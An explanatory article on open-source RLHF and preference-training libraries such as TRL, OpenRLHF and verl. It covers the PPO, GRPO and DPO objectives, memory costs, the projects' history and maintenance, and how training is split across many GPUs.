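# Open-source frameworks for RLHF and preference training

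## What must an RLHF framework do?

An RLHF framework is a software library for training a language model on preferences or rewards after the model has learned to produce text from a large body of writing. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare the model's answers, and training makes the kind of answer they prefer more likely. The name is still used, although much of the feedback now comes from other models or from programs that check answers. Large AI laboratories have private code for this work, but most other people use one of a few public libraries, such as Hugging Face's TRL, OpenRLHF, or verl, which began at ByteDance.

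A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the *policy*, and a response sampled from it during training is called a *rollout*. A framework produces rollouts, scores them, and adjusts the policy's weights so that high-scoring rollouts become more probable. These steps would make a short program, but the code gets long because as many as four large models take part, and because generating text and learning from it use the hardware in very different ways.

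### Demonstrations, preferences and scores

The best-known version of the recipe comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT. The recipe starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the model was trained to predict those answers token by token, as it had earlier been trained to predict web text. About 13,000 prompts were enough for this stage.

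Preference data came next. Contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and each ranking breaks down into pairs of a preferred and a rejected response (nine responses give 36 pairs). From such pairs a *reward model* learns to score responses. It is usually a language model whose output layer gives a single number instead of token probabilities, and its training loss for one pair is

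$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred response, $y_l$ the rejected one, $r$ the score, and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The difference between two scores therefore stands for the log odds that a person would prefer one response to the other. People are noisy judges, though. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of contractors outside their training data about 70% of the time.

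For some tasks, a program called a *verifier* can check the answer, so nobody needs to guess at preferences. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, a page of TRL's documentation, gives a verifier for mathematics in a few lines of Python. It finds the text inside the answer box, compares it with the stored answer, and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. This takes little compute, but the string comparison rejects "2.0" when the stored answer is "2".

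### One training step

Online training uses text that the policy has just produced, and it repeats one step hundreds or thousands of times. Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026) breaks this step into stages for TRL, and the other libraries follow much the same order.

1. Draw a batch of prompts from a dataset.
2. Generate rollouts with the current policy. A typical batch has 64 prompts with eight rollouts each, so 512 in all.
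3. Score every rollout with the reward model or the verifier. If the method uses a *reference model*, a frozen copy of the starting policy, that model also computes its own probability for each token of each rollout.
4. Turn scores into *advantages*. An advantage is how much better a rollout, or a single token, did than some baseline expectation. A score of 0.7 means little until one knows whether the policy usually gets 0.2 or 0.9 on that prompt.
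5. Run the policy over the rollouts again, compute the loss and its gradient, and update the weights.
6. Copy the new weights to the software that generates text, so that the next rollouts come from the updated policy. This is *weight synchronisation*.

As Lambert explains in *Lecture 4* of his course on RLHF, between these steps the framework has to store the tokens, the rewards, the reference model's probabilities, the policy's probabilities at generation time, and a mask that separates the response from the prompt and padding. At every update it recomputes only what training has changed, which is the policy's current probabilities and, in methods that train a second model to predict rewards, that model's predictions. Lambert thinks the hardest bugs are in this bookkeeping rather than in the mathematics. If the mask is wrong, for example, the run finishes normally but the model has learned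 from the wrong tokens.

### The PPO objective

Three algorithms account for most of what people do with these libraries. The oldest is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, developed on simulated robots and Atari games. The trainer maximises

$$L(\theta)=\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big],\qquad \rho_t=\frac{p_t}{p_t^{\text{old}}}$$

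The token at position $t$ is $a_t$, and $s_t$ is everything before it, including the prompt. The current policy $\pi_\theta$, with weights $\theta$, gives that token probability $p_t=\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$, and the weights that produced the rollout gave it probability $p_t^{\text{old}}$. The *importance ratio* is $\rho_t=p_t/p_t^{\text{old}}$. $\hat A_t$ is the estimated advantage, $\epsilon$ is a small number (0.2 in the original), and $\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t$ is an average over the tokens in the batch.

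Suppose a token had probability 0.10 when the policy generated it, and it turned out well. The updates raise its probability, but once that reaches 0.12, the ratio of new to old probability is 1.2, the clipped term is constant, and the token contributes no more gradient. If the token turned out badly, the updates stop lowering its probability at 0.08. If the probability has moved in the wrong direction, the minimum selects the unclipped term and the correction still applies. Clipping lets the trainer take several updates on one batch of compute-intensive rollouts without ruining the policy. In the original tests on seven simulated robot tasks, where a random policy scores 0 and the best result on each task scores 1, the clipped version averaged 0.82. Without the clip or any substitute for it, the average was −0.39, pulled down by one task on which the policy ended up worse than random.

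PPO gets its advantages from a second trained model, the *critic*, which predicts at each token the reward still to come. Write $V(s_t)$ for that prediction and $r_t$ for the reward at position $t$. Then

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t),\qquad \hat A_t=\sum_{l\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

$\delta_t$ is how much the expected return changed when the policy added token $t$. The advantage is the sum of this change and the later ones, with weights that shrink for later tokens. The constants $\gamma$ and $\lambda$, both between 0 and 1, set how fast the weights shrink. The critic trains on the squared error between its predictions and the returns estimated from the rollouts.

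The reward $r_t$ combines the reward model's score, which arrives only at the last token, with a KL penalty that the framework subtracts at every token. The penalty is $\beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)\big)$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model and $\beta$ sets the strength. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Without the penalty, the policy can drift into strange text that the reward model scores highly because it was not trained on such text.

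### The GRPO objective

A critic is typically as large as the policy, and it has a hard job: it must give an accurate value at every token when the only real score comes at the end. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper by Zhihong Shao and colleagues, drops it. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples a group of $G$ rollouts for the same prompt and uses the group's own average as the baseline:

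$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$ and std is the standard deviation. If two of eight rollouts are right and score 1 while the others score 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, the numerator is zero and the prompt teaches nothing, apart from whatever the KL penalty does.

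The trainer then maximises

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac1{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\hat A_i\big)-\beta D_{i,t}\Big)\right]$$

in which $o_i$ is the $i$-th rollout, $|o_i|$ its length in tokens, and $\rho_{i,t}$ the same importance ratio as in PPO, for token $t$ of rollout $i$. The KL penalty has moved out of the reward and into the loss. $D_{i,t}$ is an estimate of the divergence from the reference model, equal to $q-\log q-1$ with $q=\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$ for that token. It is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise.

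One drawback of this saving is that every token in a rollout receives the same advantage, so an arithmetic slip in the last line of an otherwise sound solution makes all its tokens less likely. Another is that sampling a group of outputs multiplies the generation work. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 outputs per question. The paper also used only one update per batch, which means the ratio is always 1 and the clip never acts. Hugging Face's documentation for TRL also gives one update as the default. Many later versions change the averaging, the normalisation or the penalty.

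### The DPO objective

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does away with rollouts altogether. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began with the goal that PPO pursues, to maximise the reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence from the reference model. That problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

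The best policy takes the reference model's probability for a whole response $y$ and scales it up exponentially with the reward. $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1, and nobody can compute it in practice, because it is a sum over every possible response. But one can turn the equation round and express the reward through the policy:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\Big(\log Z(x)+\log\pi^*(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\Big)$$

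The reward model's loss contains only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. Putting the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$ leaves a loss with no reward model in it:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta(y_w)-\beta\,\Delta(y_l)\big)\Big],\qquad \Delta(y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

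$\Delta(y)$ is the log of the ratio between the policy's probability for a response and the reference model's. The loss is averaged over a fixed dataset of prompts, each with a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. At the start, the policy and reference are identical, so $\Delta$ is zero for both responses and each pair has a loss of $\log 2$, about 0.69. Training lowers the loss by making $y_w$ more probable relative to $y_l$, as measured against the reference. Pairs that the policy still ranks in the wrong order get the most weight in the gradient. A smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move further from the reference. The policy does not need to generate text during training, so steps 2 and 6 of the loop disappear. It therefore learns from responses written earlier, perhaps by a quite different model, and never gets a score for what it would write itself.

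Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026) treats the succession of training methods as the main difficulty in designing an RLHF library. Reward models seemed essential under PPO and optional under DPO. GRPO then brought scoring back, often with a small deterministic function instead of a model.

### Memory for a model of seven billion parameters

How many models a method needs matters mainly because of GPU memory. A frozen model costs two bytes per parameter in 16-bit precision, or 14 GB for seven billion parameters. A model in training costs eight times as much. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, set out the standard accounting for Adam, the usual optimiser, in mixed precision, where most of the arithmetic uses 16-bit numbers and the updates use 32-bit ones:

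- 2 bytes for the 16-bit weight and 2 for its gradient
- 4 bytes for a 32-bit copy of the weight, because many updates are too small to register in 16 bits
- 8 bytes for two running averages that Adam keeps, one of the gradient and one of its square

At 16 bytes per parameter, a figure that *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses, training a 7-billion-parameter model takes 112 GB of memory. PPO trains both a policy and a critic, so it needs twice that, plus 14 GB each for the reference and reward models.

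| Method | Policy | Critic | Reference model | Reward model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 112 GB | 112 GB | 14 GB | 14 GB | 252 GB |
| GRPO with a reward model | 112 GB | none | 14 GB | 14 GB | 140 GB |
| GRPO with a verifier | 112 GB | none | 14 GB | none | 126 GB |
| GRPO with a verifier and no KL penalty | 112 GB | none | none | none | 112 GB |
| DPO | 112 GB | none | 14 GB | none | 126 GB |

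Running GRPO without the KL penalty is not unusual. The training tool Unsloth sets the penalty's coefficient to zero by default and, according to its *Advanced Reinforcement Learning Documentation*, then loads no reference model. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), a paper on mathematical reasoning with tools, also omits the penalty, and it takes its rewards from a rule-based verifier. DPO can also train without keeping a reference model in memory. Because the preference pairs never change, the trainer can compute the reference probabilities once, store them and unload the model. TRL offers this option, which is described on Mintlify's *dpo trainer* page.

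The table assumes that all four models are the same size and sit in GPU memory at the same time, but neither has to be true. Ouyang and colleagues used 6B reward models even for a 175B policy, because training larger ones could be unstable. *HybridFlow* (Sheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced verl, mentions the opposite arrangement, a 7B policy with a 70B critic and a 70B reward model. The critic alone would then take 1,120 GB.

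The totals also leave out activations, the intermediate results that the trainer keeps to compute gradients. For a model of only 1.5 billion parameters, with 32 sequences of about a thousand tokens, Rajbhandari and colleagues put these at 60 GB. Recomputing most of them on demand reduces that to about 8 GB but requires a third more computation. An H100, a common data-centre GPU, has 80 GB, so even the smallest total in the table exceeds the memory of one card unless the user uses a method such as LoRA, which trains small added matrices and keeps the base weights frozen.

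### Why generation needs its own engine

The trainer can compute the probabilities of all the tokens in a rollout in parallel, because the whole text already exists. It does this with large matrix multiplications, the work GPUs do best. Generation has to produce a rollout's tokens one at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. To produce a single token for a single rollout, the GPU must read all the model's weights from memory, but it does very little arithmetic with them. Memory speed therefore limits generation, and the GPU's arithmetic units are idle most of the time.

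An RLHF framework should generate many rollouts in parallel, so that one pass over the weights serves all of them. *Accelerating Long-Tail Generation in Synchronous RLHF Training via Adaptive Tensor Parallelism* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports decoding times for an 8B model split across eight GPUs. One decoding step took 9.64 milliseconds for one sequence and 30.87 milliseconds for 128, so producing 128 times the output took only 3.2 times as long.

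Memory again limits the number of sequences. For every token so far, the model stores a set of intermediate vectors, the *KV cache*, to avoid recomputing them at each step. In *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention*, Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023) calculated that the cache for the 13B OPT model takes 800 KB per token, or 1.6 GB for a sequence of 2,048 tokens. Generating 512 such rollouts at once would need over 800 GB. Older software wasted cache memory by reserving room for the longest possible response to each prompt, and only 20% to 38% of that memory held actual tokens. Kwon and colleagues' program, vLLM, allocates the cache in small blocks as responses grow, as an operating system allocates memory in pages. It also starts a new request as soon as another finishes. It served two to four times as many requests as the best earlier systems at the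 same latency.

An *inference engine*, usually vLLM or SGLang, generates the responses. It stores no gradients or optimiser state, which leaves more memory for the key-value cache. A *trainer*, such as DeepSpeed, FSDP or Megatron, uses that memory for gradients and optimiser state instead. A framework can work with only a trainer, and TRL by default generates rollouts with the ordinary model code, but generation is slow even with an inference engine. It took between 64% and 82% of each step in Zhao and colleagues' runs with verl and SGLang, and the share grew with the maximum response length. *RLHFSpec* (2025) reports a similar share, more than 68%. Hugging Face estimates that generating 512 rollouts for one training step on one H100 takes about 11 minutes with a 7B model and 8,000-token rollouts, and 3.7 hours with a 32B model and 32,000-token rollouts.

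For PPO and GRPO, a framework has to connect a training engine and a generation engine. The two hold the same model in different forms, often split differently across the GPUs, and the framework has to copy the updated weights to the generation engine after every round of training. For a 70B policy, this means moving 140 GB of weights each time. When the engines run on separate GPUs, the transfer can take up to 36.4% of the step time, according to Sheng and colleagues.

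## Who built the open frameworks, and who maintains them now?

OpenAI released the first influential code for training language models on human preferences, lm-human-preferences, in 2019. It accompanied a paper by Daniel Ziegler and colleagues, who used PPO and human comparisons to change how GPT-2 continued and summarised text. OpenAI left the repository as a record of that experiment, but TRL, whose first commit was made by early 2020, kept its structure. TRL's maintainers wrote in an early version of Hugging Face's *Trainer* documentation that their PPO "largely follows the structure" of the Ziegler paper. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* page still listed OpenAI's repository as its first reference in July 2026.

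TRL let people run PPO on models from Transformers, Hugging Face's library of open models, without rewriting the models. Demand was small until OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022. After that, several groups wanted to reproduce its training on models too large for early TRL.

CarperAI, a research group that grew out of the volunteer collective EleutherAI, made trlX. It began as a fork of TRL (a copy developed independently of the original) and spread the work over many GPUs, so that people could apply PPO to models of 20 billion parameters or more. In March 2023, the company HPC-AI Tech then released ColossalChat, which had a full RLHF pipeline for Meta's LLaMA models. A few weeks later, Microsoft released DeepSpeed-Chat, which could run the three stages of the InstructGPT recipe with a single script. Hugging Face published a guide to training LLaMA with RLHF that April.

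OpenRLHF dates from July 2023 and is not backed by a company. Its developers describe it as the first RLHF framework to combine vLLM with Ray, a system that schedules programs across a cluster of machines. Most later libraries use the same pair or a similar one. NVIDIA built NeMo-Aligner on its own training software. ByteDance released HybridFlow in November 2024 as verl, short for Volcano Engine Reinforcement Learning (Volcano Engine is ByteDance's cloud business). On the package page, verl's developers say that NeMo-Aligner, DeepSpeed-Chat and OpenRLHF inspired its design, so ideas from the older projects are still in use even where the projects themselves have declined.

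### PPO, then DPO, then GRPO

The builders of the 2023 libraries assumed that preference training meant PPO, with its four models and its rollouts, but within months that assumption looked doubtful. The DPO paper appeared in May 2023, and on 8 August Hugging Face published a tutorial on fine-tuning Llama 2 with DPO, according to the list of posts in the documentation for its *TRL* library. DPO needs no rollouts, so software can run it much like supervised fine-tuning. People who only wanted a better chat model then had much less reason to use a library like trlX or DeepSpeed-Chat. TRL already had good support for ordinary fine-tuning and could add DPO as one more trainer.

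The return to online training was slow at first. Pan (2026), in *From RL Papers to Framework Code*, traced the commit histories of seven frameworks to find when each method first appeared in any of them. RLOO, an online method that replaces the critic with the average score of the other rollouts for the same prompt, appeared in May 2024. A few weeks later Hugging Face published a post titled "Putting RL back in RLHF". GRPO had been available as a paper since 5 February 2024, but none of the seven frameworks had it until 20 January 2025, within hours of the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek releasing R1, a reasoning model trained with GRPO.

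R1 also changed what people wanted from a library. Teams with a verifier for mathematics or code needed no preference data, but they had to generate many very long rollouts, so fast generation again became the main engineering problem. Many new libraries followed. *Open Source RL Libraries for LLMs* (Griggs and Moritz, 2025) compares ten libraries, seven of which were first released between January and June 2025. Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, released AReaL in February, NVIDIA released NeMo-RL in March, and Alibaba released ROLL in May. In June, a group at Berkeley released SkyRL, and Tsinghua University and the company Z.ai released slime.

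Developers built these frameworks for different reasons. AReaL's developers wanted generation and training to run at the same time. SkyRL's developers wanted to train agents, which take many steps and call tools before anyone can score them. Z.ai limited slime to one inference engine, SGLang, and one trainer, Megatron, because both run very large mixture-of-experts models well. These models send each token through only some of their parts. NVIDIA built NeMo-RL to replace NeMo-Aligner. Two more frameworks came from companies that work on open models and tools. Prime Intellect built PRIME-RL, and Meta's PyTorch team announced TorchForge in October 2025.

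TRL began with PPO, but when Hugging Face released TRL v1.0 in March 2026, the stable trainers covered only supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling, DPO, GRPO and RLOO. The documentation from June and July 2026 puts PPO in the experimental part of the package, whose contents may change or be removed in any release, and PPO may have been removed by now. Pan dates the first appearance of PPO in any of the seven frameworks to December 2022, when TRL was the only one that existed, but the list of frameworks that offered PPO in October 2026 includes the other six and not TRL.

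That would be a decision about TRL, not a judgment of PPO in general. PPO was still OpenRLHF's default in May 2026. NVIDIA's NeMo-RL offered supervised fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO when Griggs and Moritz looked at it in 2025, and it had added PPO by the time of Pan's count. TRL's maintainers promote a method when enough people use it to justify the upkeep. KTO, which learns from single responses that people marked as good or bad, was a candidate for promotion in March, and by August the package page of Hugging Face's *TRL* listed it among the main trainers.

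### Downloads and stars

No public figure shows how many people train models with a given library. The usual substitutes are monthly downloads from PyPI, the public index of Python packages, and GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like or want to find again. In the table below, first releases and the stars for September 2025 come from Griggs and Moritz, the figures for March 2026 from Hugging Face, and the stars for October 2026 from Pan. A dash means the source for that column had no figure for the library.

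| Library | Main developer | First release | Downloads per month, March 2026 | Stars, Sept 2025 | Stars, March 2026 | Stars, Oct 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRL | Hugging Face | Jan 2023 | 3.0 million | 15,300 | 17,800 | 19,551 |
| OpenRLHF | no company | July 2023 | 3,600 | 7,800 | 9,200 | 10,097 |
| verl | ByteDance | Nov 2024 | 101,600 | 12,900 | 20,200 | 23,926 |
| AReaL | Ant Group | Feb 2025 | – | 2,500 | – | 5,843 |
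| NeMo-RL | NVIDIA | March 2025 | – | 800 | – | 2,074 |
| ROLL | Alibaba | May 2025 | – | 1,900 | – | 3,430 |
| slime | Tsinghua, Z.ai | June 2025 | – | 1,500 | – | 8,686 |
| SkyRL | Berkeley | June 2025 | – | 800 | – | 2,434 |
| PRIME-RL | Prime Intellect | – | – | – | 1,200 | 2,175 |
| torchtune | Meta | – | 370,900 | – | 5,700 | 5,818 |

Downloads and stars give very different indications of how widely the frameworks are used. In March 2026, TRL had about 30 times as many downloads as verl but fewer stars. It had about 800 times as many downloads as OpenRLHF but less than twice as many stars. The download gap between TRL and OpenRLHF very probably overstates the difference in their number of users.

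Part of the explanation is that many people don't install from PyPI. Someone who wants to change a training algorithm usually copies the repository from GitHub and installs that copy, which PyPI's figures don't include. OpenRLHF's developers list this as one of two ways to install it, and recommend doing either inside a Docker container, a packaged software environment. Installing from GitHub is often necessary with verl, because each of its published recipes, the scripts that reproduce particular papers, lists the verl version it needs, and for many that is a specific GitHub commit rather than a numbered release. PRIME-RL had no PyPI figure in March.

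TRL's download count, by contrast, overstates its use for preference training. The fine-tuning tools Unsloth and Axolotl depend on TRL, so installing either one also downloads TRL, even for people who never do preference training. Automated tests and cloud jobs also download packages again each time they run. Torchtune, a general fine-tuning library from Meta, is the clearest example of high downloads without recent releases. It had 370,900 downloads a month, more than three times verl's, although its last release was then 11 months old. Downloads seem to measure how much other people's scripts rely on a package. Stars have a different weakness, because people rarely remove them.

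The growth of stars over time is probably more informative than either total. From September 2025 to October 2026, slime's count rose almost sixfold, AReaL's more than doubled, and TRL's rose by about a quarter. Some time in the first half of that period verl overtook TRL. New interest has gone mostly to libraries for large-scale reinforcement learning, while TRL has remained what people install by default. (Hugging Face's comparison, which it published to launch TRL v1.0, leaves out slime, AReaL, ROLL and NeMo-RL, so it is a poor guide to that part of the field.)

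### Which large models came out of them

A better test of a framework is whether somebody has trained a very large model with it and said so. Pan read 13 technical reports on open-weight models with at least 100 billion parameters. The earliest, of January 2025, describes DeepSeek-R1, and the latest, of June 2026, covers Ling and Ring 2.6. Five name a public framework:

| Model | Size | Framework |
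|---|---|---|
| Llama-Nemotron | 253 billion | NeMo-Aligner |
| GLM-4.5 | 355 billion | slime |
| Ring-1T | 1 trillion | AReaL |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 billion | NeMo-RL |
| Ling and Ring 2.6 | 1 trillion | AReaL |

In each of these cases, the organisation that trained the model also helped develop the framework. NVIDIA trained both Nemotrons, Z.ai trained GLM-4.5, and Ant Group trained the Ling and Ring models. For seven of the remaining models, including DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, the developers used in-house systems. MiniMax did not name a framework for M1. So no laboratory in the sample trained a model of this size on somebody else's library, and TRL, verl and OpenRLHF, three of the best-known frameworks, do not appear in it.

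The sample is incomplete because it includes only reports with reinforcement learning in the title or abstract, which excludes Qwen3, and because companies choose what to disclose. ByteDance trained the reasoning preview of its closed model Doubao-1.5-pro on verl, and the project lists Alibaba's Qwen team and Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi, among those who have adopted it or contributed code. The sample also doesn't show that verl cannot handle models that large. A company called Mind Lab used it in December 2025 for LoRA training of a trillion-parameter model on 64 GPUs.

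So far, the open frameworks used at the largest scale have been companies' own training systems, released as open source. This is good evidence that slime or AReaL works under load on the company's hardware with its engineers at hand, but weaker evidence of how well the same code would work for outside users.

### Companies, universities, volunteers and foundations

Most of the libraries therefore depend on a company that needs them for its own models or products. These companies can pay full-time engineers and find faults that appear only on hundreds of GPUs. They can also change the libraries to suit their own needs. NVIDIA replaced NeMo-Aligner with a new library after barely two years. Alibaba publishes ROLL's code in bulk releases rather than through public proposals, so outsiders can see what changed but not the discussion behind it.

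Hugging Face has a different interest in maintaining TRL, since it trains few large models itself and benefits when other people use its model hub. The maintainers found that they could no longer change TRL freely, because renaming a single argument could break Unsloth and Axolotl, which together have thousands of users. They released v1.0 partly as a promise to stop making such breaking changes. TRL had reached version 1.12 by August 2026, so the promise has not slowed releases much.

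ByteDance has gone furthest in loosening control of its library, verl. In January 2026 the developers moved verl to its own GitHub organisation, verl-project, and put the recipes in a separate repository. The package page for ByteDance's *verl 0.8.0* (2026) describes the library as "initiated by ByteDance Seed team and maintained by the verl community". The same page still lists ByteDance as the author, however, and the project's page carried a recruitment notice for ByteDance's Seed team as late as November. So far, nothing public shows that control has passed to an independent body. verl does have a large community to maintain it, with 351 contributors by September 2025, compared with 391 for TRL, which is almost two years older, and 79 for OpenRLHF. None of the companies' newer libraries had more than 55. AReaL also now has its own GitHub organisation.

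Universities rarely build or maintain these frameworks alone. SkyRL comes from Berkeley, and slime is a joint project of Tsinghua and Z.ai. The non-profit Allen Institute for AI maintains open-instruct, the code behind its open models. The open-instruct repository had 3,901 stars in October 2026. OpenRLHF is the only leading library that no company or institute funds.

In October 2025 the PyTorch Foundation (2025) took in the scheduler Ray, alongside PyTorch itself and the inference engine vLLM. Many frameworks rely on Ray and vLLM, and the foundation's role means that no single company can easily close or abandon them. Seven of the ten frameworks in Griggs and Moritz's comparison use Ray and an eighth can, but TRL does without it. Anyscale, the company that Ray's creators founded, therefore overstates the dependence slightly when it says that "nearly every" open framework for reinforcement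 learning on language models is built on Ray. No RLHF framework seems to have joined the foundation itself, so whoever employs the maintainers still controls the trainers, loss functions and default settings.

### The quiet projects

Few libraries announce that they are no longer maintained. Griggs and Moritz chose libraries for their 2025 comparison partly for recent activity, and they did not include trlX, ColossalChat, DeepSpeed-Chat or NeMo-Aligner. None of the four is in Pan's October 2026 list of reinforcement learning repositories with at least 2,000 stars, either. The last numbered release of trlX dates from mid-2023. DeepSpeed-Chat was only a set of examples attached to Microsoft's DeepSpeed trainer, which is still in use, since TRL, OpenRLHF and ROLL can all run on it. TorchForge is also absent from Pan's list, but it is young and may just not have found a large audience yet.

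By March 2026, Meta's torchtune had gone 11 months without a release, though someone had changed its code a week earlier. For reinforcement learning, it supported PPO, but GRPO was still in development more than a year after DeepSeek-R1 came out. It still had hundreds of thousands of downloads a month.

The OpenRLHF developers released version 0.11.2 on 14 September 2026, and the last change to the main branch came three days later. When Pan reviewed the frameworks in mid-October, OpenRLHF had not changed for a month, while the other six had all changed within the past week. Work has probably resumed. The *OpenRLHF* page on Enterprise DNA, a software directory, lists a push 11 days before the page's latest check. The star count from that check matches a reading of 14 November, which suggests that the push came in early November, though it may have gone to a side branch. The same page gives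 a median wait of 50 days for a first reply to a reported problem, with 317 problems and requests open. For a project that runs largely on spare time, the slow replies seem a more serious sign than a month without changes.

When maintainers stop updating a framework, people can still use its code. TRL and OpenRLHF both have the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone copy and continue them, and an old experiment will usually still run on the old versions of its dependencies. But an RLHF framework depends closely on the internals of its inference engine, and those engines change every few weeks. The developers of verl tell users to avoid all of vLLM's 0.7 series because of bugs that exhaust memory, and in May 2026 OpenRLHF's developers recommended vLLM 0.19.1 or later. If nobody updates a framework to match, its users are stuck with an engine that cannot load models released since. They also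 cannot easily add GRPO or a newer correction.

Some users fork the code. trlX began as a fork, and miles, a fork of slime, had 3,165 stars in October 2026, more than NeMo-RL, although slime itself is still well maintained. Most users presumably switch to another library, which takes more work than the similar feature lists suggest because each library has its own configuration files, data formats and default settings. Repeating a trlX experiment in verl therefore changes much of the setup as well as the library.

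Newer projects increasingly build on a library that is unlikely to be abandoned. Unsloth, Axolotl, Alibaba's ms-swift and the agent-training library ART rely on TRL for reinforcement learning, while RAGEN and rLLM, which also train agents, use verl. This saves a lot of duplicated work, but a large part of open research on preference training now depends on these two codebases, and a mistake in either can affect many papers at once.

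## How do frameworks spread RLHF across many GPUs?

PPO on a 7-billion-parameter policy needs about 252 GB of GPU memory, not counting activations, and a 70-billion-parameter policy needs about ten times as much. Framework developers therefore have to decide which GPUs hold which model and how to divide each model among its GPUs. In the simplest designs, generation and training alternate.

The best way to divide a policy across GPUs for training is rarely the best way to divide it for generation. On eight GPUs, a trainer may split a 7B policy into eight parts, while generation usually runs faster with four copies of the policy, each split over two GPUs. The framework then has to rearrange the weights at every step, a process called *resharding*.

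### Ways to divide a model

In *data parallelism*, every GPU holds a full copy of the model and works on its own share of the batch. The GPUs average their gradients before each update, so the copies stay identical. This is simple, but a large model and its optimiser state don't fit on one GPU. ZeRO, the method behind the DeepSpeed trainer, still divides the batch but stores only a slice of the weights, gradients and optimiser state on each GPU. To run a layer, the GPUs fetch its missing slices from one another, then discard those slices afterwards. FSDP is PyTorch's version of this method.

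*Tensor parallelism* splits the matrices inside each layer across several GPUs, which compute the layer together. They exchange partial results at every layer, so it works best inside one machine, where the links between GPUs are fast. *Pipeline parallelism* gives each GPU a run of consecutive layers. It needs less communication, but some GPUs sit idle while the pipeline fills and drains. NVIDIA's Megatron trainer combines both with data parallelism. *Expert parallelism* places the sub-networks of a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, called experts, on different GPUs and sends each token to the GPUs that hold the experts selected for it.

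ZeRO works well in training because the GPUs use each layer they fetch to process thousands of tokens. In generation, they would use it for only one token per rollout, so they would have to send one another nearly the whole model for every token. Frameworks that train with ZeRO therefore generate with tensor parallelism, or with a full copy on each GPU if the model is small enough.

### Switching layouts on the same GPUs

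DeepSpeed-Chat uses a *colocated* design, in which all four PPO models share the same GPUs and take turns running. *DeepSpeed-Chat* (Yao, Aminabadi and colleagues, 2023) calls the component that manages the policy a hybrid engine. The engine trains the policy with ZeRO. Before generation, it gathers the slices of the policy's weights, divides the weights again for tensor parallelism, makes room for the KV cache, and switches to faster inference code. It reverses these steps after generation.

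Colocation needs only one copy of the policy, and no GPU is reserved for a model that is waiting. Yao and colleagues trained a 13B policy this way on eight 80 GB A100s in nine hours, for about $290 of cloud time. The drawback is that the GPUs must exchange model weights when they switch from training to generation. Sheng and colleagues calculate that with $N$ GPUs, each one receives $(N-1)/N$ of the model at every switch, which is almost 140 GB for a 70B policy. In tests of a 70B policy on 32 GPUs, OpenRLHF's developers found that these switches took 11% of DeepSpeed-Chat's running time.

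The hybrid engine is also hard to extend. Its fast inference code supported only some model architectures, and OpenRLHF's developers had to fix bugs in it before it would run Llama 2. The engine mixes code for the algorithm, the model's arithmetic and communication between GPUs, and Sheng and colleagues think adding Megatron-style parallelism might mean rewriting the whole system.

### Separate GPUs for each model

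OpenRLHF originally gave each model its own GPUs, with Ray to start the workers and pass data between them. For a 7B policy on 16 GPUs, the developers assigned four GPUs to training the policy, four to the critic, two each to the reference and reward models, and four to vLLM. One step runs as follows:

1. The vLLM engines generate the rollouts.
2. The reference model, reward model and critic score them.
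3. The policy and the critic train at the same time, both with ZeRO.
4. The trainer sends the new weights to vLLM over the network.

This setup leaves much of the hardware idle at any moment. By the developers' own timings, generation took 56% of the step, during which 12 of the 16 GPUs were idle. The setup also has to keep two copies of the policy synchronized. Yet the four GPUs running vLLM finished generating in 263 seconds, while DeepSpeed-Chat needed 590 seconds with all 16, so vLLM's output per GPU was about nine times as high. In this test, at least, a good inference engine mattered far more than keeping every GPU busy.

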